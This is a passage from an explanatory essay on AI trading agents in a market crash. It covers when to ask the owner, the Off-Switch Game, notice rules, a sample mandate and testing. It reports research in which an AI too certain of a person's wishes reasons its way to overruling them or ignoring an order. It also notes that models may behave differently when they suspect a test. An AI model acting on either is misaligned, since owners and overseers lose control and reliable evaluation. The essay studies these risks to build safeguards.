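But the outcome becomes less certain. If each price movement is independent of the last, the typical size of the total movement grows with the square root of time. A year has about 9,828 ten-minute trading periods (39 a day for 252 days). With annual volatility of 16%, a fairly ordinary level, the typical ten-minute movement is 16% ÷ √9,828, or about 0.16%. The table also includes volatility five times as high, which is possible in a crash.

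| Delay before selling $46,000 of shares | Typical gain or loss in a calm market | Typical gain or loss in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | $75 | $370 |
| Two hours | $260 | $1,290 |

About two-thirds of outcomes would fall within these amounts if price movements followed a bell curve. In a real crash, extreme movements are more common than a bell curve implies.

The average price change during a delay could also differ from zero. If thousands of other agents are halfway through selling, the price may well be lower in ten minutes, and if the fall is about to reverse, it will be higher. An agent can rarely tell which, so it should not count on a delay to improve the price. It should treat a delay as extra risk. That risk matters to an owner who wrote a rule to limit losses, but hardly matters to one who is content to hold the shares for twenty years.

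### When to ask the owner

An agent can compare the cost of a delay with the benefit of asking. Let *q* be the probability that the instruction still matches what the owner wants, *L* the cost of carrying it out if it doesn't, and *d* the cost of waiting for an answer. An agent that acts immediately has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L*. If asking removes that risk, the agent should ask when

(1 − *q*)*L* > *d*

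In the opening case, the owner's rule is to sell half the shares after a 5% loss. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the owner still wants this. An unwanted sale could mean trading costs, tax and the risk that prices rise before the owner buys back, which together might be as bad as losing $1,000. The expected benefit of asking is then 0.1 × $1,000 = $100.

The agent should message the owner immediately at noon. Asking then causes no delay, because exchanges have halted trading until about a quarter past twelve. If the owner would pay $300 to avoid two more hours of unwanted risk, waiting until two o'clock for a reply costs more than the $100 it might save, so the agent should sell once trading resumes. Waiting that long would be worthwhile only if *q* were below 70%.

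The agent should estimate *q* from what the owner has said and done. If the owner wrote the rule two years ago and said last week that short-term losses no longer bothered them, *q* might well be below 70%. As in the test for unforeseen cases, the agent should not use its own price forecast.

The agent has much less time to ask the owner if the account is leveraged, meaning it uses borrowed money. Suppose the price has dropped to $85 in the earlier example of 1,000 shares and a $50,000 loan. The owner's share of the account is now about 41%, and the broker can sell once it falls below 40%, which would take a further price drop of only 2%, to $83.33. The owner has told the agent to sell shares to repay the loan if the price goes below $86. Suppose also that a forced sale would cost the owner $2,000 more than an orderly one, and that *q* and *L* are the same as before.

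With the crash volatility used above, the chance of reaching $83.33 is about 1.4% in ten minutes and 48% in two hours. Multiplying by $2,000 gives the cost of waiting:

| Time spent waiting for an answer | Expected cost of waiting | Expected benefit of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | $28 | $100 |
| Two hours | $960 | $100 |

The two amounts are equal after about 15 minutes. The agent could therefore ask the owner and wait ten minutes, but if it waited for a two-hour meeting to end, there would be an almost even chance that the broker could sell first.

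An agent will rarely know these inputs precisely, but the rule is still useful because it often gives the same answer across a wide range of guesses. In the leveraged account, for example, a two-hour wait makes sense only if a forced sale would cost less than about $210.

### The off-switch game

The rule for asking assumes that the owner's answer will be right. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an AI safety paper, shows what happens when that answer might be wrong. It models when a machine would have a reason to let a person switch it off. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

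If the person always decides correctly, proposing is never worse than the other two choices, because the person permits the action when it is good for them and stops it when it isn't. Proposing is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

Suppose an agent is considering a sale. It thinks there is a 70% chance that selling is worth $2,000 to the owner and a 30% chance that it does $3,000 of harm. Selling immediately is worth $500 on average, and not selling is worth nothing. The value of asking depends on how the owner answers:

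| How the owner answers | Average result of asking | Compared with selling immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | $1,400 | $900 better |
| Wrongly one time in five | $940 | $440 better |
| Wrongly two times in five | $480 | $20 worse |
| Approves every sale | $500 | No difference |
| Refuses every sale | $0 | $500 worse |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the gain from proposing an action, when the machine's beliefs about its value follow a bell curve:

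gain = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ is the value the machine expects the action to have, and σ measures how unsure the machine is of that value. E[π′] measures how much more likely the person is to permit the action as its value to them increases. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge, and the second is what the machine would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. If the person's answer has nothing to do with what is good for them, the first term is zero and asking cannot help.

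"The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. A frightened owner is far more capable than a toddler, but may still give an answer they would reject when calm. The paper's model probably understates this problem because it treats mistakes as random and as less likely when more is at stake. Fear tends to push people in one direction, and it may be worst when the most money is at risk.

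The rule for asking can take account of such mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that the owner gives an answer they would later disown, and suppose that a wrong answer also costs *L*. Acting immediately goes wrong with probability 1 − *q*, while asking goes wrong with probability *e*. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − *q* − *e*)*L* > *d*

If the agent is 90% sure of the instruction but the owner has a 15% chance of answering badly, asking makes a mistake more likely, even if the delay does no harm. This is a concern in the opening case, because the owner may have written the 5% rule to avoid making this decision in a crash. The agent should therefore announce the sale and give the owner a way to stop it, rather than ask an open question such as "What would you like to do?" If a nervous owner doesn't reply, the planned sale goes ahead, but an owner who has really changed their mind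 can still object.

The game, taken literally, also gives a machine a reason to overrule people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a machine has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a machine will keep deferring to a person of limited rationality only if it is uncertain. An agent convinced that everyone who sells in a crash regrets it could conclude that it should ignore an order to sell.

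A trading agent should use the calculation only to decide whether to ask the owner a question. It should comply with the owner's answer, and with any order the owner gives without being asked. The agent's estimate of *e* is likely to be poor, given how many false alarms Elkind and colleagues' network would have raised.

An agent can also be too unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine with too little confidence is ineffective, though one with too much is hard to correct. Their game also leaves out any loss from waiting, which would make asking the owner constantly even less attractive.

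### The European rule on 10% losses

European regulators have had to decide whether telling people about a loss helps or frightens them. Under EU rules that Britain kept after Brexit, a firm managing a private client's portfolio had to notify the client when the portfolio fell 10% below its value in the last regular statement, and again after each further 10%. The rule also covered accounts with leveraged investments. A client whose last statement showed $100,000 would hear from the firm at $90,000, $80,000 and so on. The 7% loss in the opening case would not trigger a notice.

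If a client was invested entirely in an S&P 500 fund and their last statement was from the peak on 19 February 2020, the 10% drop rule would have triggered three notices by 23 March, when the index had fallen 34%. Many managers considered the rule a blunt instrument that caused anxiety and panic, according to Portfolio Adviser's *FCA halts 10% drop rule amid coronavirus pandemic*.

On 31 March 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, relaxed the requirement for six months. Its *Dear CEO Letter to firms providing services to retail investors about coronavirus* (2020) cites firms' concerns about the effect on consumers and the work involved in a volatile market. Firms still had to send one notice in each reporting period, but after that they could send general updates instead.

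The FCA repeatedly extended this arrangement while the Treasury reviewed the rule. The Treasury was undecided at first, and its *Wholesale Markets Review Consultation Response* called the case for changing such reports "not conclusive". Later in 2022 the Treasury decided to abolish the notices from 18 January 2023 (Burges Salmon, *Government removes MiFID II's 10% depreciation reporting rule*). The FCA removed the last part of the rule, which applied to certain smaller firms, on 23 October 2025. The FCA's *The MiFID Organisational Regulation* (2025) describes the Treasury's aim as reducing the regulatory burden while keeping an appropriate degree of protection.

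The EU is going the same way, but more slowly. *EU reaches political agreement on the Retail Investment Strategy* (2025), from Luxembourg's banking association ABBL, reports that a December 2025 deal would remove the notices "to prevent panic selling". In its *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026), the European Commission expects the new rules to apply from July 2029.

None of this shows that the notices made people sell. The firms that complained about panic also had to pay to send the notices, and the FCA's letter reports their concern but gives no evidence for it. A good test would compare clients who had lost slightly less than 10% with those who had lost slightly more. The two groups would be nearly identical, but only the second would have received a notice, so a jump in selling at the threshold would suggest that the notices caused it.

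The complaint is still plausible, because a notice of this kind gives the client bad news but no decision to make. An agent should send a special message about a loss if an instruction is about to apply, a deadline is approaching, or the owner has asked for such messages. Otherwise it can include the loss in its regular report, and answer honestly if the owner asks sooner.

### How to word the question

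The FCA's conditions for relaxing the rule are a useful guide to what a message should contain. In *10% depreciation notifications*, the FCA expected firms to put the fall in context, remind clients how to check their portfolio's value, and explain how to get in touch. The aim was to help people make a considered decision "rather than act on impulse".

At noon in the opening case, the agent could write: "Your fund is down 7% today, about the same as the whole market. Your account is worth $93,000. Trading is halted until about 12:15. Under your rule, I'll sell 500 of your 1,000 shares when it resumes. You can reply KEEP to hold all the shares, or give me a minimum price. If I don't hear from you by 12:15, I'll sell as planned."

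The message gives the facts the owner needs to decide, including that the fall is not specific to this fund. It mentions the loss once and avoids words such as "crash", "plunge" and "urgent". The deadline is real, and the agent explains where it comes from. An invented deadline would push the owner into a hasty answer, and a countdown clock probably would too.

The agent should offer the owner a few specific options. Someone checking a phone during a meeting can easily compare "keep all the shares" with "sell half," but would struggle to compare eight strategies. The agent should also avoid adding options that make the situation seem worse. An owner who planned to sell half might not have considered selling everything until the agent suggested it.

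If the owner doesn't reply, the agent should follow their existing instructions. Silence is good evidence that the owner has not cancelled the 5% rule, but it is no evidence that they agree to something new. If the agent wrote "I'll sell everything unless you object", it would be taking authority the owner never granted. If no instruction applies, the agent should normally leave the account as it is.

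### When the owner cannot be reached

The owner may not see the agent's message in time because they are in a meeting, on a flight or asleep, particularly if the agent trades overnight. The agent should therefore multiply the benefit of waiting by the chance that a reply will arrive in time.

Suppose the owner in the opening case has not replied by a quarter past twelve. After fifteen minutes of silence, the agent might estimate a one-in-ten chance of hearing back in the next ten minutes. Waiting is then worth about a tenth of $100, or $10. If two hours of unwanted risk cost the owner $300, ten minutes cost about $25, so the agent should sell, as it said it would.

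If the owner had written no rule and didn't reply, the agent should instead leave the shares alone, because it would have no instruction to carry out. It should keep its message short enough for the owner to deal with at two o'clock.

Leveraged accounts are the hardest case. If the owner of the account with the $50,000 loan had left no instruction about repaying it, doing nothing could lead to a forced sale. An agent with general discretion over the account could sell 85 shares at $85 and put the proceeds, about $7,200, toward the loan. That would raise the owner's equity from 41% to 45% of the account, and the broker could not force a sale unless the price fell to about $78. The owner would have more time to reply and would keep most of the shares. An agent without such discretion can only keep trying to reach the owner, so anyone who borrows to invest should decide beforehand what the agent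 may sell.

Owners can make themselves easier to reach by giving the agent a second way to contact them, such as a phone call that rings even when the phone is silenced, and by listing the hours when they are usually unavailable. They could also name someone else who may answer in their place, although that person would need clear authority to approve a trade.

Late replies can cause trouble too. Suppose the agent asks at noon whether to sell at about $92, and the owner replies "yes" at two, when the price is $84. The owner may not know the price has fallen. The agent should put an expiry time on each question and, if the reply comes later, confirm the decision with the owner at the new price before acting. If the owner replies "keep" after the agent has already sold, the agent should report the sale and ask before buying the shares back, because the owner's reply was only about whether to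 sell.

### Owners who approve everything

Asking for approval is less useful if the owner has stopped reading the requests. An agent that trades once a day and asks for approval each time sends about 250 requests a year. If all of them are harmless, the owner may get used to tapping "approve" without looking, a habit often called approval fatigue. If the agent then asks to sell $46,000 of shares in a crash, the owner might approve it just as quickly.

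In the off-switch game, an owner who approves everything provides no information, so asking produces the same result as acting immediately, except that it adds a delay and a record that makes it look as if the owner made the decision. That record could protect the broker or the agent's maker in a dispute, which gives them a reason to prefer more requests than the owner can read carefully.

If the owner reads only one request in four, they catch only a quarter of the mistakes, and the $100 benefit in the opening case shrinks to $25. Unnecessary questions reduce the benefit because they make the owner less likely to answer the next important one properly. Some owners will become so annoyed that they switch approvals off, and then nobody checks the large orders either.

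The obvious remedy is to ask less often. An owner could let the agent make routine trades of up to $500 without approval and require it to ask about anything larger or any sale of more than a tenth of the account. The monthly purchase would then go through without a request, and requests would be rare enough that one to sell half the portfolio would stand out.

Important requests should also require more than a tap. The agent could ask the owner to choose between keeping and selling, with neither option preselected, or to type the number of shares. This takes a few extra seconds and makes an automatic answer less likely. It would be a nuisance for a $200 purchase of Ford shares, and if the agent used it for every trade, the owner would soon learn to complete this step without thinking too.

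## Writing the behaviour down and testing it

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the models that run Robinhood's in-app agents, both publish long documents on how their models should behave. These documents favour carrying out the owner's 5% rule in the opening case, but they don't specify most of the details an agent needs at noon. An owner can supply many of those details in one page of instructions. The agent's provider then has to test whether it follows those instructions while prices are falling.

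### What the developers' documents settle

OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. The Model Spec now has five core values, and OpenAI calls one of them, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026)). Instructions follow a chain of command. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within both. In Robinhood's app, the owner is the user and Robinhood is presumably the developer, so an owner could not override a limit that Robinhood had set.

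Under the Spec, preferences that a model infers from context never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site. An agent might infer from the retirement goal that the owner would rather hold, but it could not use that inference to set aside the 5% rule. Under the Spec, a model should also avoid treating a one-off request as a lasting preference. If the owner once told the agent to ignore a bad day, the rule still applies to the next one.

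When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, a model should state its assumption or ask. In the Spec's example, an agent that automatically pays bills asks before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed. The case of the two price feeds that disagree is similar, because there too a specific fact casts doubt on an otherwise routine instruction.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that a model should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, but should not treat its forecast of their eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made". In the November case, where the owner orders a sale they had earlier told the agent to prevent, this supports reminding the owner once and then selling.

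Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules, a contrast Mowshowitz also draws. It says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and can voice a concern about an instruction and still follow it. Claude should take special care before destructive actions, since that is when stopping for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. The constitution also acknowledges that waiting for people can take a lot of time, and encourages Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay, such as making its choices easy to reverse.

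This advice is hard to apply in a crash because selling and waiting are both partly irreversible. General documents like these also cannot specify how many minutes to wait for a particular owner or the lowest price that owner would accept.

Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are obvious, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. The example of the changed bank details is arguably one of these, since almost everyone would want the agent to ask. KIberblick notes that OpenAI concedes its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

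### A sample mandate

Fund managers call a client's written instructions a mandate. For the opening case, the owner could write this one:

1. Purpose: This money is for my retirement in about 20 years. I want it to grow, but I'd give up some growth to avoid a very large loss.
2. Cash needs: I don't expect to need any of it before then. I keep six months of living costs elsewhere and will tell you if that changes.
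3. Limits: Hold only the S&P 500 fund and cash. Never borrow, trade options or sell short. Never sell more than 500 shares in a day unless I order it myself.
4. Sell rule: Check the account once an hour. If it is down more than 5% since the previous close and two separate price sources agree, sell 500 shares, even if the whole market is falling. Set a limit 2% below the latest price, and never accept less than 85% of the previous close. After one sale, this rule is off until I switch it back on.
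5. Buying back: Starting a month after the sale, put the proceeds back into the fund in five equal monthly purchases.
6. Pause: Place no orders during a trading halt, or while the price sources disagree. Cancel your own unfilled orders, but never block mine. Resume when the reason for the pause ends.
7. Questions: Message me before a sale under clause 4, and ask about anything this page doesn't cover. If I don't reply in five minutes, phone me, then my sister. She may cancel a sale but may not order one.
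8. No answer: After 15 minutes, carry out clause 4 as written. If no clause applies, leave the account alone.
9. My own orders: If I order something that conflicts with this page, remind me once, then do it.
10. Report: Within ten minutes of a sale or pause, tell me what happened, at what price, under which clause, and what you couldn't do.
11. Expiry: This page expires in six months unless I renew it. After that, ask before every trade.

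At noon in the opening case, the fund is down 7%, both price sources show $93, and trading has halted. The agent messages the owner, then phones the owner and the sister. If nobody answers, it waits for the first price after the halt, which is $92, and places an order to sell 500 shares at $90.16 or better. The sale brings in about $46,000.

Clause 5 adds the buy-back condition that the original rule lacked. The agent would reinvest $9,200 a month for five months. If the fund cost $98 throughout that period, the owner would get back 469 of the 500 shares. At $80, the owner would get 575.

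The mandate is an illustration, and another owner could just as reasonably replace clause 4 with an instruction to hold through any crash. It also has at least one gap: if the mandate expires halfway through the purchases in clause 5, the agent has to ask before each remaining purchase, and an owner who ignores its messages stays partly in cash. Testing should uncover problems like this before a crash happens.

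### What belongs in fixed rules

Ordinary software can enforce much of this mandate without involving a language model:

| Part of the mandate | Fixed rule | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Reject loans, options and oversized sales | Explaining a rejected order |
| Sell rule | Check the loss, both prices and the lowest price, and allow one sale | Noticing events the page did not foresee, such as a share split |
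| Pause | Start and end it | Telling the owner why |
| Questions | Keep the deadlines and place the calls | Wording the question and understanding the reply |
| The owner's own orders | Confirm who is giving the order | Distinguishing an order from a worried remark |
| Report | Attach the broker's record of each order | Describing it in plain language |

As a rule of thumb, a clause belongs in software if two careful people would always agree on whether the agent had followed it. They would agree on whether the agent sold more than 500 shares, but might disagree on whether "I can't take much more of this" is an order to sell.

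The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, is a useful precedent. It requires brokers to block orders that exceed credit limits, appear to be duplicates, or appear erroneous because of their price or size. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a customer cannot loosen them. A trading agent's limits need the same separation from the model, because a 500-share limit that the model could edit would be no more reliable than the model itself.

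The EU's 2017 technical standards for algorithmic trading require firms to set price ranges and maximum order sizes. Firms must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat, much as clause 4 allows one sale. Once a strategy reaches that limit, the system shuts off until a designated person switches it back on. Firms must test an algorithm before first use and after any substantial update, keep the test environment separate from live trading, and start with limits on what the algorithm may trade.

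Academic trading agents often lack such controls. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven designs and found that none enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. Commercial products may do better. For example, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents with user-written rules and a separate check before they act.

Fixed limits can weaken over time because, according to the opinion piece from CFA Institute, firms widen them to reduce manual overrides and then never tighten them. If the owner raises the limit to 1,000 shares for one sale, the software should restore the 500-share limit the next day.

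These controls also cannot detect an unwanted sale if the order looks ordinary. An order to sell 500 shares at $92 would pass all of them, whether the owner had asked for it or the model had placed it in response to an alarming headline. Only a test of the whole agent can catch the second case.

### Cases that differ in one fact

A good way to test the agent's judgement is to give it pairs of cases that differ in only one fact. That fact should change what the agent does in some pairs and make no difference in others.

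| Same in both cases | The one difference | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The fund falls 7% | The mandate has the 5% sell rule, or tells the agent to hold in any crash | Sell 500 shares under the first mandate and none under the second |
| The owner orders the agent to sell everything, against the mandate | The wording is calm or frightened | Give one reminder, then sell, in both cases |
| The mandate has the 5% rule and one source shows $93 | The other source shows $93 or $99 | Sell if they agree and pause if they don't |
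| The owner does not reply for 15 minutes | A clause covers the event, or none does | Carry out the clause, or leave the account alone |
| The agent orders a sale of 500 shares | All 500 sell, or only 200 do | Report the number actually sold |

The agent should get credit only if it handles both halves of a pair correctly. An agent that sells in every crash would get half of the individual cases in the first row right, but no pairs. Testers also have to keep new facts out of the frightened message, because mention of a lost job or a caller who wants the money moved would give the agent a legitimate reason to respond differently.

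Four measures cover most of what the owner needs to know:

- Adherence is the share of cases requiring an action in which the agent takes exactly that action.
- The needless-sale rate is the share of cases requiring no sale in which the agent sells anything.
- The needless-question rate is the share of cases already settled by the mandate in which the agent stops to ask. A notice that it is about to sell doesn't count as a question.
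- Truthful reporting is the share of reports that match the broker's records, including orders that failed.

Testers should not average these measures, because an agent that never trades has a perfect needless-sale rate, and one that asks about everything may never make an unauthorised trade. If the mandate leaves real doubt, testers can judge whether the agent should have asked by using the earlier rule, which weighs the chance of a mistake against the cost of waiting.

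### Which facts drive a model's advice

Paired cases show whether a single fact matters. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, developed a way to compare the influence of many facts at once. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other characteristics varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4) built each client a portfolio from the same 20 investment products. Ross and Lo then fitted simple statistical models that predicted the recommended portfolios from the clients' characteristics.

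Clients' own descriptions of their risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight in most of the models, which gave shares to aggressive clients and bonds to conservative ones. Age and investment timeline usually mattered much less than risk tolerance, and income barely mattered. The full GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly.

To measure this concentration, Ross and Lo squared each characteristic's share of the weight and added the squares:

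concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

With ten equally important characteristics, the score is 0.1. If one has 88% of the weight and the other nine split the rest equally, the score is about 0.78. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for its recommendations on shares, and the statistical model explained 88% of the variation in those recommendations. The language models often wrote fluent explanations that mentioned other facts about the client, so reading a few answers would not have revealed the problem.

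Testers could use the same method on a trading agent. They would invent 1,000 owners with different time horizons, cash needs, savings elsewhere and instructions, put them all through a 7% fall, and see which facts predict a sale. High concentration, where one or two facts predict most sales, is sometimes appropriate. If the owner has written a clear sell rule, that rule should decide almost everything. If there is no rule and the agent has discretion, an upcoming house deposit should matter a great deal, but a box marked "conservative" should not trigger a sale on its own.

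### Owners who push

Ross and Lo's clients submitted a profile and received a portfolio, but real owners argue, hurry and change the subject. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing technique in which a program generates many inputs to find the ones that cause failures. Here the inputs are conversations with plausible users, and a failure is a breach of the role the model has to play.

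One of the five roles was a financial adviser with four principles: fiduciary duty, honesty and compliance, staying within the role, and confidentiality. The researchers combined these with four kinds of request and four styles of conversation to make 64 combinations. A planning model chose which combinations to try next, another model played the user, and a third scored every reply. Each test had 240 eight-turn conversations. The researchers tested three models in each role, for a total of 15 tests.

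Each test covered at least 89% of the 64 combinations. When the researchers simply asked a model to invent difficult users, those users covered only 39–69%, and the conversations revealed fewer kinds of failure. Anyone who tests a trading agent by writing down the awkward customers that come to mind may miss failures in the same way.

Models failed most often when the role required them to withhold something the user wanted. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized Chinese model, often breached its fiduciary duty as an adviser. The study counts recommending a specific purchase or sale without knowing the client's finances, goals or tolerance for risk as such a breach. As a tutor, the same model gave students complete solutions or breached its role just as clearly in 83.6% of conversations. But models can also fail in the opposite direction. In a fantasy game, two models playing a villain often ignored the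 player's signal to stop, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 more often dropped the role when it should have stayed in character.

A trading agent could likewise be too compliant or too reluctant, and the test has to define both faults correctly. In RoleFUZZER, an adviser breaches its duty if it skips its questions because the client is impatient. That standard makes sense when the client wants a recommendation. But if an owner has heard the reminder and orders a sale, the agent would breach its duty by asking more questions.

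When a conversation produces a failure, the program can also make the user more or less forceful while keeping the situation the same, which suits the pair of calm and frightened messages. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that their grid has no separate dimension for emotion, so a test for market panics should add one. It should also use longer conversations, because eight turns may not be enough to reproduce an afternoon of worried messages.

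### Good answers and good outcomes

A model can give excellent answers without improving what investors do. *SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated investors who traded Chinese funds at real historical prices from February 2021 to January 2026. Each investor combined four language-model roles. One focused on losses, one on gains and one on other people, and the fourth made the final decision. The 27 types of investor differed in risk tolerance, financial knowledge and wealth.

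The researchers adjusted the simulation to match patterns in the behaviour of 7,199 real users, setting aside a fifth of those users to check the result. They then ran each simulated investor through the same prices with and without an adviser. The difference between the two runs is the adviser's effect within the simulation. Records of real customers cannot be used to measure this effect directly, because nobody observes what the same customer would have done without advice.

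| Adviser | Investor outcomes | Quality of content | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed personalised rule | 64.9 | 56.3 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5 | 64.1 | 68.2 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 64.1 | 81.0 | 63.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.1 | 76.7 | 62.7 |
| Neutral information only | 61.0 | 15.4 | 54.0 |
| Fin-R1, a specialised finance model | 58.7 | 51.0 | 56.4 |

DeepSeek's content scored far higher than the fixed rule's, which gave guidance based on the investor's profile and portfolio. But investors did slightly better with the rule, though the difference of less than one point may be too small to matter. Investors who used the specialised finance model did worse than those who received only neutral information, even though the model's content scored much higher.

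The total score also includes value to the adviser's business. The published scores are consistent with weights of 70% for investor outcomes, 20% for business value and 10% for content. Without the content component, the fixed rule would have come first. A test of an agent that works for the owner should leave out business value, because the agent should get no credit for benefiting the broker.

These results support putting as much of the mandate as possible into fixed rules, but they don't show how an agent would handle a fast crash. The advisers talked to investors but did not place orders, and the simulation advanced one trading day at a time.

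### Crashes the model remembers

Famous crashes are convenient for testing because detailed prices and headlines are available, but the model may have learned in training how they ended. If testers replay 9 March 2020, the agent's training data may include the further two weeks of falls and the recovery that followed. If the agent doesn't sell, they can't tell whether it was following the mandate or using what it had learned about the rebound. Wang and Saxena's test of the White House hoax illustrates the problem, since Gemini stopped being cautious once the researchers removed Obama's name.

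Memory could also have affected Gong and colleagues' results, because the models' training data may have covered part of the period they were advising on. The fixed rule had no such advantage, which makes its performance more impressive.

Testers can disguise a real crash by changing the date, the fund's name and the price level, so that a drop from $100 to $93 becomes one from $64 to $59.52. They can also replace the headlines with invented ones, and divide the day into ten-minute pieces and rearrange them, which keeps the sharp price movements but changes their familiar order. Comparing the agent's behaviour on the original and disguised versions gives a rough measure of how much it relies on remembering the crash. If it holds its investments in 90% of runs of the real day but only 60% of runs of the disguised one, much of its apparent calm probably came from knowing what happened next.

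Each history should also have two endings, one in which prices recover after noon and one in which they keep falling. The agent has the same information at noon in both, so its decisions at that point should differ only by chance. A larger difference would mean that something had given away the ending, such as a headline with a later date.

Wholly invented crashes avoid the memory problem but can be too tidy, because a simple random price generator will not produce trading halts, missing prices or contradictory news reports unless testers add them. An artificial market may also make the model suspect that it is being tested. Under the Model Spec, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a situation looks like an evaluation. Testers cannot assume that it will, so they should compare its behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in realistic ones.

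### Many copies at once

Agents that pass every individual test can still be dangerous in large numbers. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a needless sale during a crash. If their mistakes are independent, about ten will sell. If the agents always act alike, there is a 99% chance that none will sell and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The average is ten in both cases, so a test that runs one agent at a time cannot distinguish between them.

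Testers should give many copies of the agent different mandates, expose them all to the same event, and record how many sell and how quickly. The worst runs are more informative than the average. Testers should also feed the orders into a simulated market, as Wang and Saxena's study did, so that early sales affect the prices other agents see.

The test should include the agents' usual tools, because search results may make agents more similar even when their owners are very different. Ross and Lo found that web search made recommendations more alike across clients for three of their four models. With GPT-5.4, the average overlap between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

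### How little a clean record proves

Suppose an agent makes no needless sales in 300 independent test runs. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1% at 95% confidence. For other numbers of clean runs, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs.

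| Independent runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures if 150,000 accounts faced the same event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14,250 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 15 |

The last column uses the number of agent accounts that Robinhood reported in September. Even one failure in 300 runs raises the highest plausible rate to about 1.6%.

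In October 2008, only about 0.31% of the households in Elkind and colleagues' study sold nearly everything. An agent would need almost 1,000 test runs without such a sale to show that its rate was lower. The comparison is loose, because some of those households had good reasons to sell and the study counted sales over a whole month. Still, a few dozen successful runs cannot show that an agent is steadier than the average investor.

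Small failure rates also add up over many decisions. An agent with a 0.1% chance of making a needless sale each trading day has about a 22% chance of making at least one in a year of 252 trading days. Testers therefore need to run the agent through many quiet days as well as crashes.

The runs must also be independent. Running 30 scenarios ten times each gives 300 results, but an agent that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again. Statisticians account for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of repeats and *r* is the correlation between them. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 runs give only as much information as about 55 independent ones. The highest plausible failure rate is then more than 5%. Adding new scenarios is usually more useful than repeating existing ones.

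A clean test record is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave after a company changes the model, prompt or tools. The EU's requirement to retest after a substantial update is a sensible minimum.

### From simulation to real money

A model simulating an owner can imitate a frightened message, but it has nothing to lose. Gong and colleagues say that their simulation cannot replace a study of real investors, and their results apply to Chinese fund investors in a particular period. Simulations are also poor at showing how an owner's habits change over months, such as whether the owner stops reading approval requests.

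A test can also mislead by assuming that an order at $92 fills at $92, that the price feed works and that the broker's app responds. Any of these assumptions can be wrong when trading is heaviest.

A company can close part of the gap by running the agent on live prices without sending its orders. This avoids the memory problem because the model can't have been trained on prices that recent. But the company has to estimate what price each order would have received, and the owners know their money is safe. The company may also have to wait a long time for a crash.

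The next step is to let a limited number of owners use the agent with small sums. This tests real orders and owners' reactions, although losing 7% of a $1,700 account may not frighten someone who has $100,000 elsewhere. A small trial also reveals almost nothing about the effect of many agents selling together, because a thousand accounts of that size hold $1.7 million, too little to move a large fund's price. That risk can be tested with real money only once the agents hold enough to cause damage.
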